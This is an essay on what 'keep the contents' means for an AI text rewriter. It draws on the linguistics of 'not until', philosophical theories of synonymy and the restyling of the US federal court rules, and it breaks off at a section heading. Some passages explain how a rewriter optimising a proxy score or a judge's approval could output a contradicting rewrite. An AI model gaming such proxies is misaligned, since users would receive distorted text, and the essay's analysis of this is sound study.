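# Specifying "keep the contents" for a text-rewriting AI

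## The task, and three things "the contents" can mean

Text rewriting is the task of producing a differently worded version of a text, and a system that does this is a *rewriter*. Editors do it by hand, and language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, now do it on request. People often ask them to "improve the wording but keep the contents". This instruction divides a text into *style*, meaning whatever the rewriter may change, and *content*, meaning whatever it must keep. Style includes word choice, register (how formal the text sounds) and sentence structure.

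People can usually tell at a glance whether two sentences mean the same thing. But nobody has defined "the same thing" in a way that a system can safely train on, or that a second system can use to check the first. This is a small, everyday example of a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. The problem is how to turn a request that seems clear to the person making it into something a machine can compute.

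As a formula the task is short. Given a text x, find a text y that

maximises S(y) subject to M(y) = M(x).

S is a function that scores a text for style, and M is a function that picks out a text's content. Most of the difficulty is in specifying M. A user who cannot define good style can still show a sample of it. The Decoder's *New prompt method rewrites text in any style without changing its meaning* describes a method from University of Maryland researchers in which the model imitates the style of a sample text, with help from a linguistic framework for analysing registers. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) found enough agreement among professional writers about the stylistic faults of AI-generated text that their edits can serve as examples too. Mistakes in S are also easier to catch, because anyone who reads a clumsy sentence notices it, while a mistake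 in M shows up only when somebody compares y with x or with what the author had in mind.

A system could perhaps learn M from examples as well, such as pairs of sentences that people have marked as equivalent. But whoever marks the pairs has to decide whether a lost hint or a shifted emphasis counts as a change, and making that decision means supplying most of the missing definition. Philosophers have proposed criteria for synonymy but haven't settled on one. One prominent tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* traces to W. V. Quine and Saul Kripke, denies that there are facts about the meanings of expressions at all.

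### One sentence and four rewrites

Take as the source: "The committee did not approve the budget until Tuesday." Four candidate rewrites are:

- A: "It was Tuesday before the committee approved the budget."
- B: "The committee approved the budget on Tuesday."
- C: "The committee dragged its feet and only passed the budget on Tuesday."
- D: "The committee did not approve the budget on Tuesday."

The source literally means only that no approval came before Tuesday, but readers infer more. In *Punctual Until as a Scalar NPI*, the linguist Cleo Condoravdi lists what "didn't … until" implies when the verb describes a completed event. "The bomb didn't explode until yesterday" implies that the bomb exploded, that it exploded yesterday, and that it could well have exploded earlier. We can compare the rewrites by applying the same implications to the committee.

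| Rewrite | Approval took place | It came on Tuesday | It could have come sooner | What is new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | yes | yes | nothing most readers would notice |
| B | yes | yes | no such hint | a firmer date |
| C | yes | yes | yes | blame |
| D | open | no | open | a denial about Tuesday |

A is equivalent to the source for most readers. B loses the suggestion of delay and reads like a calendar entry. In C, the blame comes entirely from "dragged its feet". The rest of C stays close to the source, since Condoravdi treats "only", in sentences such as "He only left yesterday", as a counterpart of "not until". The difference between a late committee and one that dragged its feet is partly a matter of *connotation*, the attitude or tone an expression conveys beyond what it refers to. For example, "thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same person, but only "thrifty"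 is a compliment.

D differs from the source by one word, but an ordinary reader takes it to contradict the source. English has many such pairs. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a test suite of negated sentences for language models, includes "Not even Ed approved of the plan" and "Not only Ed approved of the plan". Ed did not approve of the plan in the first sentence, but he did in the second.

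Linguists distinguish two kinds of inference that help describe more exactly what each rewrite keeps. One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, B entails that the committee approved the budget at some time. An *implicature*, a term the philosopher H. P. Grice coined, is something a speaker conveys that doesn't follow from the literal sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives metaphor, irony and understatement as familiar examples. Implicature also lets people mislead without lying, as a later version of the entry points out, so a rewriter that treats it as dispensable can do real damage.

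The usual test is cancellation. A speaker can take back an implicature without contradiction, but not an entailment. The implications of the source differ on this test. "He didn't leave until Sunday, if not later" is fine, so the date is open to revision. But "He didn't come until six, and he may not have shown up at all" is not. *Until-phrases as obligatory free choice items* (Staniszewski) and *Until's Janus head* (Zeijlstra and Iatridou, 2019) both report that a speaker cannot follow "Hana didn't leave until 9" with "I don't know if she left later".

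In Condoravdi's explanation, the sentence asserts that no approval came before Tuesday and presupposes that one came at one of several possible times. Together these put the approval on Tuesday or later. "Not until Wednesday" would have been a stronger claim, because a budget not approved before Wednesday was also not approved before Tuesday. A speaker who knew the stronger claim to be true would normally have made it, so the reader concludes that it is false and that the approval came on Tuesday.

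If this is right, B omits the delay and also states the date more firmly than the source does, because it asserts what the source only leads the reader to conclude. It would also follow that the literal contents of the source and D are compatible, since both would be true if the committee had approved the budget on Wednesday. A checker that looked only for contradictions between literal contents would therefore accept D.

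Other linguists classify these contents differently. On Lauri Karttunen's analysis, which Condoravdi revises, the source presupposes an approval on Tuesday or before, so the date follows without guesswork about the speaker. Renaat Declerck makes the date itself a presupposition. Staniszewski derives even the fact that the event happened as an implicature, which the grammar produces obligatorily. These linguists mostly agree on what the sentences convey but disagree about which mechanism conveys it, so an instruction such as "keep the entailments, never mind the implicatures" would mean something different under each theory.

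People who build test data for language models also have trouble separating entailments from implicatures. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) is a dataset for testing what models infer about unfamiliar entities from connectives such as "because" and "for example". In one example, "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York" suggests that Austin has no tall buildings. This inference is an implicature because the speaker can add that Austin does have some, just fewer. The team debated whether another group of inferences were entailments or implicatures, could not settle it, and left them out of the dataset.

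A change of verb that an editor might make without thinking can move an implication from one class to the other. Condoravdi contrasts "He didn't come until six" with "He wasn't there until six". Only the second allows the speaker to add that he may not have shown up at all.

### The sentence, its author and its reader

So far "content" has meant what the sentence conveys to a competent reader who knows nothing else. A person who asks for a rewrite may have something different in mind. *Speaker meaning and linguistic meaning*, a topic page in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, distinguishes linguistic meaning, which an expression has whatever the context, from speaker meaning, which in the sense that goes back to Grice is what a speaker intentionally communicates. "Content" could also mean what the reader takes away, which may differ from the speaker's meaning because readers have to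 infer that meaning. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) describes this as inference to the best explanation of the speaker's behaviour, with no guarantee that the listener finds the best one.

M can therefore stand for what the sentence says, what the author intended, or what the reader takes away. Any two of these can differ, but in much everyday prose all three are the same, which is probably why the instruction feels clear.

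*Sentence and author.* Suppose that Tuesday has passed and the committee has still not approved the budget. The secretary writes "The committee did not approve the budget until Tuesday", meaning that by Tuesday there was still no approval. A Greek speaker could easily make this mistake. English uses "until" both for a state that lasts up to a certain time and for an event that happens only then, while Greek, Condoravdi notes, uses *mehri* for the first and *para mono* for the second. The draft reports an approval that never happened. A rewriter that preserves the sentence's meaning will repeat the error in different words. One that preserves the secretary's meaning has to write "By Tuesday the committee had still not approved the budget". That contradicts the draft, and nothing in the draft shows that the secretary meant this.

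*Sentence and reader.* A newsletter prints B. Readers who already know that the budget was due the previous Friday learn that the committee was late, while the others learn only a date. Both groups read the same sentence, so the sentence alone doesn't determine what a reader learns from it.

An author and a reader can understand the same sentence differently. Suppose a columnist thinks the committee behaved badly and writes the source sentence as a dry reproach, but most readers take it for a neutral report. The columnist then asks a rewriter for a livelier version with the same content.

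In the columnist's case, C adds blame that the original sentence doesn't express. But the columnist intended that blame, so C may be the most faithful of the four to the intention, because it gets the blame across to readers. It still distorts what readers took from the original. Whether C keeps the contents therefore depends on whether "the contents" means what the sentence says, what the columnist intended, or what readers understood.

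The candidates also differ in how easily a system can access them. The input contains the sentence, but there is no agreed way to measure its meaning. Most users probably care about the author's intention, but the rewriter has to infer it from a draft that may express it badly, or ask and try the user's patience. Reader reaction, meaning what a text makes its readers believe, feel or do, is the easiest to measure, since readers can answer questions or give ratings. That makes it tempting to train on, even where it is the furthest from what the author wanted.

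### Standing in for M

Without a usable M, the builders of a rewriter give it a *proxy objective* they can compute. This is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its builders want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people or machines target it.

A deliberately crude proxy, the number of the source's nine words that reappear in the rewrite, shows how this happens. D contradicts the source but scores highest, with 8. A, B and C each score 5, so the count cannot separate the faithful version from the one that drops the delay or the one that adds blame. The count might have worked reasonably well as a rough check on human editors, because an editor who keeps most of the words seldom reverses the meaning by accident. A system that searches for high scores has no tendency to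 avoid such reversals unless it acquired one in training.

More refined measures compare *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text. Texts used in similar ways get similar lists, so the distance between two lists can be used to estimate how much the texts differ. People cannot read the content off the numbers. *Alignment from equivariance II*, a post about how to work out what an AI "means", starts from this problem and proposes a test that does not require reading them. If an agent speaks English and German, its moral beliefs should stay the same after a translation from English to German and back. The test checks for "same answers" instead of "same meaning", which is workable but depends on the quality of the questions and the translation.

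Proxies matter most when a system trains on them. In *reinforcement learning*, a system produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The system receives only the score, not the intention behind it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, about the alignment proposals of the researcher Paul Christiano, says that a system trained on human approval learns to optimise for something like the rating people would give each action. A rewriter with this kind of reward learns to produce texts that its judge accepts as faithful, so whether they are faithful depends on the judge.

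*Dr Genré* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method for general text rewriting, splits the reward into separate objectives for agreement with the instruction, coherence across the whole text, and conciseness, which here means avoiding unnecessary edits. The split suits the method's tasks, which include correcting false claims and so sometimes require changing the content. In one example, the rewriter has to replace a statement that a person's birth date is not publicly available with the date itself. The conciseness objective protects the rest of the text, but it is an imperfect proxy for "keep the contents", since D changes the contents with a single-word edit.

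### Returning the text unchanged

Returning the text unchanged (y = x) satisfies the constraint M(y) = M(x) perfectly for any function M, whether M stands for the sentence, the author's intention or the effect on a given reader. But it is useless, because S(y) = S(x) and the user gets back the text that needed improving. A program that does nothing therefore gets the top score on any measure of content alone. Its output keeps all nine words and is at distance zero from the source in any embedding.

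Builders can replace the constraint with a penalty and maximise S(y) − λ·d(x, y), where d is the measured difference in content and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. If d ranks the rewrites wrongly, builders need a better d, because raising λ cannot correct the ranking. For example, a d based on word overlap is 4/9 for A, 1/9 for D and 0 for the copy. With invented style scores of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for D and 0 for the source, the rewriter picks A when λ is below 0.9, D when λ is between 0.9 and 1.8, and the copy when λ is above 1.8. Raising λ therefore moves the output from a faithful rewrite to a contradiction, and only then to an unchanged copy.

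How much a rewrite can change without distorting the text depends on how fine-grained M is. *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text* (Alpert, 2026) takes the strictest position, that every rewrite changes the meaning. Alpert counts emphasis as part of what an author conveys, so even A fails by that standard, because it moves Tuesday to the front. If M registers every such shift, only x itself meets the constraint, and the only solution is to return the text unchanged, which is useless. Alpert's claim is a stated principle, not a finding, and most users who ask for better wording would surely accept A.

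Alpert's practical advice is more permissive than the principle. Her policy for engineers at the company Clay lets them use AI for brainstorming, drafting and proofreading as long as they stand behind every sentence of the result. She argues that information gets lost when the rewriter lacks the author's detailed understanding of what the text was for, so she wants the author to check the output against that understanding. This check doesn't require a definition of M, but the author has to read every line carefully.

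## Philosophers' tests for sameness of meaning

A definition of M would settle when a rewrite y keeps the content of its source x. Philosophers have looked for such a definition since the late nineteenth century, though not with editing in mind. Much of their debate grew out of a puzzle about logic. "No unmarried man is married" is true whatever "man" and "married" mean, because its truth depends only on "no" and "un-". "No bachelor is married" is not true by its form alone, yet we can know it is true without surveying bachelors. The usual explanation is that the second sentence becomes the first when we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) sets out this explanation in order to attack it. Philosophers call sentences of both kinds *analytic*, meaning true because of what the words mean. The explanation requires an account of synonymy,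 and the proposed accounts range from loose to strict.

### Same reference

On the loosest account, two expressions mean the same if they refer to the same thing. This works fairly well for "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for one Roman orator, but even there it has odd results. If a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence, then "Cicero admired Tully" and "Cicero admired Cicero" have the same content, as Saul Kripke points out in *A Puzzle About Belief*.

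Two expressions can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. Gottlob Frege's example is "Morning Star" and "Evening Star". Both refer to Venus, but astronomers had to discover this by observation. If the expressions had the same meaning, anyone who understood them would already have known it. Quine's example for general terms is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which may well apply to exactly the same animals but differ in meaning.

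The criterion is much worse for whole sentences. Frege held that a sentence refers to its truth value, and the logician Alonzo Church gave an argument for this in 1943. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* presents a short version. Let S be any true sentence, and consider the class of all things x such that x = x and S is false, which is empty because S is true. S is logically equivalent to "that class is the empty class", so Church takes the two sentences to have the same reference. Since "that class" and "the empty class" refer to the same thing, we can swap them without changing the sentence's reference and get "the empty class is the empty class". The same steps work for every true sentence, so all true sentences have the same reference.

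Suppose the committee did approve the budget on Tuesday. A and B then have the same reference as the source, and D does not. But "Venus is a planet" also has the same reference as the source, so a rewriter held to this standard could replace the minutes with any true statement.

### Same truth value in every possible world

On a stricter account, two sentences mean the same thing if they are true in exactly the same *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. This test distinguishes having a heart from having a kidney, since there could have been an animal with one and not the other. It also rules out "Venus is a planet" as a rewrite of the minutes. Two sentences pass exactly when each entails the other, so the test appeals to anyone who wants to automate the check.

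Mathematics breaks it. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so "2 + 2 = 4" comes out synonymous with every theorem in every textbook. Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, built a sharper example out of two properties of a positive integer n:

- P: n is less than 3.
- Q: there are positive integers x, y and z such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ.

Fermat's Last Theorem implies that P and Q are true of the same numbers, namely 1 and 2. Church had to suppose that the theorem was provable, and Andrew Wiles proved it forty years later. Before the proof, a mathematician could reasonably believe that some number had Q but not P. Replacing "Q" with "P" in a report of that belief turns it into the belief that some number had P but not P, which nobody could reasonably hold.

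A rewriter could exploit the same gap by padding the text with a necessary truth. "The committee did not approve the budget until Tuesday, and 97 is a prime number" is true in the same possible worlds as the source.

Rewrite C fails because in some worlds a hard-working committee still needs until Tuesday. D fails because it is false in any world where the approval came on Tuesday. B passes on Karttunen's analysis of "not until" but fails on Condoravdi's, under which the source is still literally true if the approval came on Wednesday. The criterion is precise, but applying it requires agreement on what the source literally means.

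### Same structure and equivalent parts

Rudolf Carnap tried to repair this in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947) by comparing sentences part by part. Linsky's *Synonymity* (1967) explains the proposal. Two expressions are *L-equivalent* if the rules of the language alone guarantee that they apply to the same things. Two sentences are *intensionally isomorphic* if they combine their parts in the same way and each part is L-equivalent to its counterpart.

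For example, "2 + 5" is isomorphic to "II sum V", because "2" matches "II", "5" matches "V" and "+" matches "sum". Word order does not matter, so "5 > 3" is isomorphic to "Gr(V, III)", where "Gr" means "greater than". But "7 > 3" is not isomorphic to "(2 + 5) > 3", because "7" has no parts to match "2", "+" and "5", even though "7" and "2 + 5" are L-equivalent. The criterion therefore distinguishes most mathematical truths from one another and also excludes the remark about 97.

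Church found that it was still too loose. A language's designer can use single symbols for P and Q. These symbols are L-equivalent and have no parts to compare, so the Fermat example applies again. Church therefore required matching symbols to be synonymous, and called this relation *synonymous isomorphism*. This works in an artificial language whose designer lists the synonyms, but English has no such list. Even for his own example, Church had to decide more or less arbitrarily that "fortnight" means "a period of fourteen days" and not "a period of two weeks", because the dictionaries either left the point open or disagreed. His criterion can extend synonymy from words to sentences only after someone has specified which words are synonymous.

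In other cases the criterion is too strict. Linsky objected in 1949 that two formulas can fail to be isomorphic merely because one spells out an abbreviation. Carnap replied that the ordinary notion of synonymy is imprecise and listed seven possible replacements for it.

The strictness matters for editing because a good stylistic change often rearranges a sentence's parts. A fails the test because the source combines "not" with "until" and A contains neither. D also fails, but it is closer because it has the same structure as the source and only one mismatched word. A checker that gave partial credit for matching structure would therefore rank D above A, as the crude count of shared words did.

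### Interchangeability in every context

Under the strictest of the four criteria, two expressions are synonymous if we can swap them in any sentence without changing its truth value (*salva veritate*, in Leibniz's phrase). The philosopher Benson Mates argued that synonyms have to pass this test. If the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its words, swapping synonyms cannot change that meaning, and sentences with the same meaning have the same truth value.

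Familiar synonyms nevertheless fail the test, because swapping them can make a true sentence false. "'Bachelor' has fewer than ten letters" is true, but "'Unmarried man' has fewer than ten letters" is false. Quine was willing to treat a quotation as one long word and exempt the words inside it from the test. Linsky doubts that this deals with titles, since replacing "Brothers" with "Male Siblings" in *The Brothers Karamazov* gives the title of a book nobody wrote. Reports of what people think are harder to set aside. For example, Jones may want to know whether a bachelor is an unmarried man, but he surely does not want to know whether a bachelor is a bachelor.

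One could reply that Jones doesn't know the word "bachelor". In 1950 Mates published an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. The version below uses an example that Church supplied later.

1. Take two sentences that a proposed criterion counts as synonymous, such as "Marius's seventh consulate lasted less than a fortnight" and the same sentence with "a period of fourteen days" in place of "a fortnight".
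2. Use them to build two longer sentences. (i) Whoever believes that the consulate lasted less than a fortnight believes that it lasted less than a fortnight. (ii) Whoever believes that the consulate lasted less than a fortnight believes that it lasted less than a period of fourteen days. These differ only by the swap, so the criterion counts them as synonymous as well.
3. Put "Nobody doubts that" in front of each. The results again differ only by the swap.
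4. "Nobody doubts that (i)" is true. "Nobody doubts that (ii)" is false if even one person doubts (ii).
5. Synonymous sentences cannot differ in truth value, so the criterion is wrong.

The person in step 4 can be a fluent speaker who has thought hard about belief reports and is unsure whether (ii) always holds. Some philosophers are unsure about this, so they are actual counterexamples. Mates was writing against Carnap, but his argument threatens any criterion that allows two different sentences to be synonymous.

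Church replied that nobody can really doubt (ii) without doubting (i). German has no single word for "fortnight", and the literal translation is *Zeitraum von vierzehn Tagen*, "period of fourteen days", so (i) and (ii) have the same German translation. "Mates doubts (ii) but does not doubt (i)" therefore becomes a contradiction in German, and since the choice of language cannot affect the logic, it must be a contradiction in English too. Church thinks Mates has confused (ii) with a claim about English words, namely that whoever fits the description "believes that it lasted less than a fortnight" also fits the one with "a period of fourteen days". A person can doubt that claim while accepting (i).

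One objection is that a translation into a language without the word may lose a difference that English can express. Church answered that German is no more deficient for lacking this word than for lacking one for fifty-four days and six hours. His answer is persuasive if "fortnight" is only an abbreviation, but that is close to what he needed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Church against several critics, including Tyler Burge, who argued that doubts about the words lead back to doubts about the things. But it leaves open how a person who understands both expressions could doubt the claim about English words.

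A rewriter has much less room to reword some passages than others. Suppose the minutes also contain the sentence "The treasurer asked whether 'not until Tuesday' ruled out Wednesday". Putting B's "on Tuesday" inside the quotation marks makes the question silly. All four rewrites fail the criterion if it is taken literally, because a person could believe the source and still wonder about A.

### Goodman and Quine against exact synonymy

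Nelson Goodman accepted that no two different words have exactly the same meaning. In *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949), he tried to explain meaning using only words and the things they apply to. Neither "centaur" nor "unicorn" applies to anything, so they apply to the same things but differ in meaning. Goodman located the difference in compounds such as "centaur picture" and "unicorn picture", since some pictures are centaur pictures but not unicorn pictures. He called the things a word applies to its *primary extension* and the things its compounds apply to its *secondary extensions*. On his account, two terms mean the same exactly when their primary extensions match and all their secondary extensions match too.

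No two terms pass Goodman's test, which requires their matching compounds to apply to the same things. According to Goodman, the written phrase "a bachelor that is not an unmarried man" is a bachelor description, even though no such bachelor could exist, but it is not an unmarried-man description. The compounds "bachelor description" and "unmarried-man description" therefore apply to different things. A similar phrase can be written for any pair of terms. *A reconception of meaning* objects that this proof in effect relies on quotation, which Goodman had excluded, because only the phrase's wording makes it a description of one kind and not the other.

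Goodman concluded that likeness of meaning is a matter of degree, and that only an expression compared with itself reaches the maximum. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, only contrived phrases separate "bachelor" from "unmarried man", while "centaur" and "unicorn" differ in interesting compounds such as "centaur picture" and "unicorn picture".

Quine objected to the available definitions of synonymy. He argued that dictionaries cannot define it, because lexicographers only report which expressions speakers already use as synonyms. He also rejected the test of whether two expressions can be swapped without changing the truth of any sentence, because the test's strictness depends on what the language can express. In a language that can only state which things have which properties, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass the test,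 although they differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" to the language makes the test strict enough. "Necessarily all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true, so if swapping in "unmarried men" preserves truth, "Necessarily all and only bachelors are unmarried men" is true too. But this works only if "necessarily" means "analytically", and synonymy was supposed to explain what "analytic" means. Quine made an exception for abbreviations introduced by explicit agreement.

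In *Word and Object* (1960) Quine went further and argued that translation is indeterminate. He imagined a linguist working on an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker calls out "Gavagai". This could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since anyone who sees or points at one also sees or points at the other. To ask further questions, the linguist must first decide which local words mean "same" and "another", and a different decision there can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could disagree and still fit everything speakers do and would do. If so, the linguist could not find out which manual is correct by collecting more data, because there would be no further fact to discover. This would also weaken Church's reply to Mates, which assumes that a sentence has one correct German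 translation.

### Agreement without a definition

In *In Defense of a Dogma*, Grice and Strawson (1956) replied that Quine had moved too quickly from the lack of a satisfactory definition to the conclusion that there was nothing to define. People who use the word "analytic" mostly apply it to, withhold it from, and hesitate over the same sentences, including ones they haven't seen before. Grice and Strawson argued that if people agree on an open-ended range of cases, they must be responding to some real difference between the cases.

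Grice and Strawson also pointed out that if it made no sense to call two sentences synonymous, it would make no sense to call a translation correct or incorrect. It would even be hard to say that sentences have meanings. If we can ask what a sentence means, then we can call two sentences synonymous when every true answer for one is a true answer for the other. They offered this definition to show that we must accept both sentence meaning and synonymy or reject both, and did not claim that it clarified anything.

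Grice and Strawson's "In Defense of a Dogma" argues that Quine wanted a strict definition of sameness of meaning that used none of the related terms, and that few important words have such a definition. We don't call "true" or "morally wrong" meaningless just because their definitions are circular. We can explain such words informally, through examples. If a neighbour claims that her three-year-old understands Russell's Theory of Types, a difficult piece of logic, we don't believe her, but we know what would prove her right. If she claims that her three-year-old is an adult, we don't understand her.

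This seems right as a reply to the extreme view that synonymy is an illusion, though it has limits that Grice and Strawson partly conceded. Speakers could also agree because they share a mistaken theory, in which case they would be tracking something other than what they thought. And some people deny having the intuitions. Goodman wrote to Quine and Morton White in 1947 that he could not tell whether a given sentence was analytic, because he lacked even implicit criteria. His complaint is more convincing for "analytic", a technical term, than for "means the same", which everyone learns as a child. Jerrold Katz later made such everyday judgements the test of semantic theories, arguing that a theory of meaning cannot be correct if it gets the intuitive facts about synonymy wrong.

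The main difficulty for a rewriter is cases like B. Most speakers would agree that A means the same as the source and that D does not, but they might well hesitate over B, the kind of rewrite an editor produces every day. The agreement Grice and Strawson describe also concerns sentences people ordinarily come across. A system searching for high scores may produce sentences of a kind nobody has had to judge before, and past agreement is weaker evidence about those.

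### The same for a purpose

Alpert, a software engineer, claims that every rewrite changes the meaning. Goodman reached a similar conclusion by proving that any two expressions differ in some way, however trivial, whereas Alpert is concerned with differences that readers notice. Quine would have accepted much of this. He remarked that no two expressions are identical in their psychological associations or poetic quality, but he set that kind of synonymy aside because he was after a less demanding one.

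It doesn't follow that no rewrite keeps the content. The premise is that every y different from x changes some feature of the text, but the conclusion requires that at least one of the changed features always belongs to the content. The first word changes from "The" in the source to "It" in A, and nobody would count that as content, though some readers might count the new position of "Tuesday". Whether A keeps the content depends on which features belong to the content, and the premise doesn't settle that.

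Alpert's argument also applies only to rewriters who know less than the author. An author who revises her own draft also changes the text, but may bring it closer to what she meant. Alpert's claim is plausible for the documents she discusses, but much less so for a bus timetable. She describes technical specifications, status updates and incident reports as "proof of thought" because writing them is supposed to make engineers think a problem through. If readers use a document to judge what its author understood, its emphasis and structure are part of its content.

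Some of Goodman's critics drew a similar conclusion about synonymy in general. According to Linsky, ordinary-language philosophers, who studied how people use words in everyday life, held that two terms can be synonymous "for certain purposes". The terms then have to be interchangeable only in the contexts that matter to the discussion. Quine allowed something similar in his account of how philosophers replace a vague word with a more precise one. The new word has to preserve how the old one is used in certain "favored contexts", and two replacements can both do this even if they differ everywhere else.

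We can apply this idea to whole texts. Let P be the purpose a text serves, and let Q(P) be the set of questions that readers with that purpose need it to answer. A rewrite keeps the content for P if it gives the same answer as the source to every question in Q(P). The committee sentence might serve several purposes:

| Purpose | Questions in Q(P) | Rewrites that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording when the money became available | Did the committee approve the budget, and on what day? | A, B, C |
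| Reviewing how quickly the committee works | The same, and could the approval have come sooner? | A, C |
| Printing a neutral news item | The same again, and does the text blame anyone? | A |
| Quoting the minutes in a dispute | What are the exact words? | none |

Adding questions to Q(P) can only shrink the set of acceptable rewrites. If Q(P) is empty, any text is acceptable. If it contains every question one could ask about a text, including what its first word is, only the source is acceptable, which is also where Goodman's argument leads.

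This explains how people can agree that A is a good rewrite even though it differs from the source. It is less helpful as an instruction to a machine, because somebody has to write down Q(P). Linsky noted in 1967 that nobody had yet given a careful and complete account of how people use "synonymous" in practice. Users who ask for better wording rarely state a purpose, let alone a list of questions. A list can also omit something the user cares about. C passes as a record for the performance review, although it blames the committee, because no question on that list is about blame. One text can also serve several purposes at once, as when the finance office and a local newspaper both read the minutes.

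A purpose-relative standard is easiest to apply when the people responsible for a text can say in advance what must stay the same. Some translators try to produce the same effect on a new audience, which is hard to observe. The lawyers who rewrote the United States court rules in plainer English had the narrower goal of preserving each rule's legal effect.

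## Rewriting the United States court rules for style only

Federal courts in the United States follow separate sets of rules for appeals, criminal cases, civil cases and evidence. Between 1998 and 2011, committees of judges, practising lawyers and law professors rewrote all four in plainer English and promised that the changes were only stylistic. The rewritten civil rules took effect in 2007 and the evidence rules in 2011. The U.S. Courts website later listed the bankruptcy rules as on track to follow in December 2024.

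The work began because the rules had become inconsistent. Hinkle (2010), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that different rules expressed the same thought in different words, or used the same word for different thoughts, and that both invited misreading. Many sentences were also hard to follow. Kimble (2005), in *Guiding Principles for Restyling the Civil Rules*, gives the example of a 37-word sentence about pleadings (the documents in which parties set out their claims and defences) that contain alternative statements, some of them legally inadequate. Under the 17-word replacement, "the pleading is sufficient if any one of them is sufficient".

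### Who could object

Joseph Kimble, a professor of legal writing, was the style consultant for the civil rules. He and his colleagues wrote the first draft. Two experts on procedure, one of whom was Edward Cooper, a law professor and the civil committee's reporter, then searched the draft for possible changes in meaning and listed them in detailed memoranda. The consultants revised the draft, and a Style Subcommittee reviewed it. The civil committee split into two groups, each taking half the rules, and then met as a whole. Finally, the Standing Committee, which supervises all the rules committees, reviewed the text. This process took two and a half years and produced more than 600 documents. The public then had ten months to comment.

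The committee did not approve a new wording if a "significant minority" of a group thought it changed the substance of a rule. A U.S. Courts account of the evidence project describes the same protocol. But Kimble (2025) recalls in *Redrafting the Federal Court Rules* that once members accepted that a change was purely stylistic, the consultants' version prevailed whether or not the members liked it. The civil committee wanted to make a few changes that might affect meaning, and it put those on a separate track.

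One group worked on style, the S in S(y) subject to M(y) = M(x), and another protected the meaning, M. If enough people in the second group thought an edit had changed a rule's meaning, the old words stayed, however much the edit improved the style. They could veto an edit without agreeing on what the rule meant.

The committees still had to decide what they were preserving. They could not consult the original drafters of 1938, and courts no longer followed some of the rules to the letter. According to Cooper (2004), in *Restyling the Civil Rules*, they adopted the principle that a new text may express what a rule has come to mean in practice, even if the old text appears to mean something else. Rule 55(a), for example, directed the court clerk to record a default against a party who had failed to defend "as provided by these rules". Read literally, this covered a party who had clearly tried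 to defend, but in a way the rules don't describe. Courts had rejected that reading, so the committee deleted the phrase. It explained in its official note, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Civil Procedure*, that the deletion reflects the rule's "actual meaning".

The committee took the content of a rule to be what courts did with it, so it did not count this edit as a change of content. A checker that compared only the two sentences would have counted it as one, because the sentences do differ in meaning.

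### The four-part test

In the evidence project, the Style Subcommittee had the last word on style and the evidence committee had the last word on substance. Someone therefore had to classify each disputed change before anyone could decide it, and the evidence committee wrote a test for this purpose. The final version is in the committee's note to Rule 101, in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence*. A change is substantive if it meets any one of four conditions:

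1. It could lead to a different ruling on whether a piece of evidence is admissible, for example by making the standard stricter or looser.
2. It could change the procedure for reaching that ruling, such as the deadline for an objection or the need for a hearing.
3. It reorganises a rule in a way that would alter how courts and lawyers think and argue about admissibility.
4. It alters a "sacred phrase", one so familiar that changing it would unduly disrupt practice and expectations.

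The first condition protects outcomes under existing practice "in any circuit". Circuits are the regional divisions of the federal appeals courts, and they can interpret the same rule differently, so a wording that could change rulings in one circuit was substantive even if it suited most others. A single verb can raise this question, as in Rule 104(b). The rule used to provide that the court "shall admit" evidence whose relevance depends on some further fact, once there was sufficient proof of that fact. A side-by-side draft from the U.S. Courts changed this to "may admit", which a judge could take as permission to refuse. In the final version, the proof "must be introduced", and "may" applies only to admitting the evidence before the proof arrives.

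The second condition protects the procedure for reaching a ruling. If a party has to object earlier than before, she can lose an argument that the old rule would have let her make, even if the standard for admitting evidence is the same.

The third protects habits of reasoning, and the committee's example is a merger of Rules 104(a) and 104(b). Under 104(a), the judge decides preliminary questions such as whether a supposed medical expert is a qualified physician. Under 104(b), which applies when the relevance of evidence depends on a further fact, the proof only has to be sufficient to support a finding that the fact exists. A merged rule could state both standards correctly and lead to the same rulings, but lawyers used to asking which provision applies would have to learn a new way to argue. The committee's working version, as Hinkle reports it, counted only fundamental changes of this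 kind. The final version omits "fundamentally" and so covers more changes.

These three conditions concern what people use the rules for, so they resemble the purpose-relative standard in the previous section. The fourth protects the words themselves. The committee's examples are "unfair prejudice" and "truth of the matter asserted". Kimble lists several more from the civil rules, including "failure to state a claim upon which relief can be granted". The committee changed none of them, though Kimble concedes that it could easily have improved some of them without changing their meaning.

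There are practical reasons for this caution. Lawyers recognise these phrases and connect them with the decisions that interpret them. A new phrase might weaken that connection even if it meant the same. It would also invite litigation, because legal readers presume that different words have different meanings, as the evidence committee observed in its draft note. A rewriter therefore has to copy a sacred phrase exactly. Kathryn Schaffzin disagreed in a 2010 article, arguing that the committee should restyle the sacred phrases too. The U.S. Courts included her article in the readings for a symposium on the new evidence rules.

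### "Shall", "should" and "shall" again

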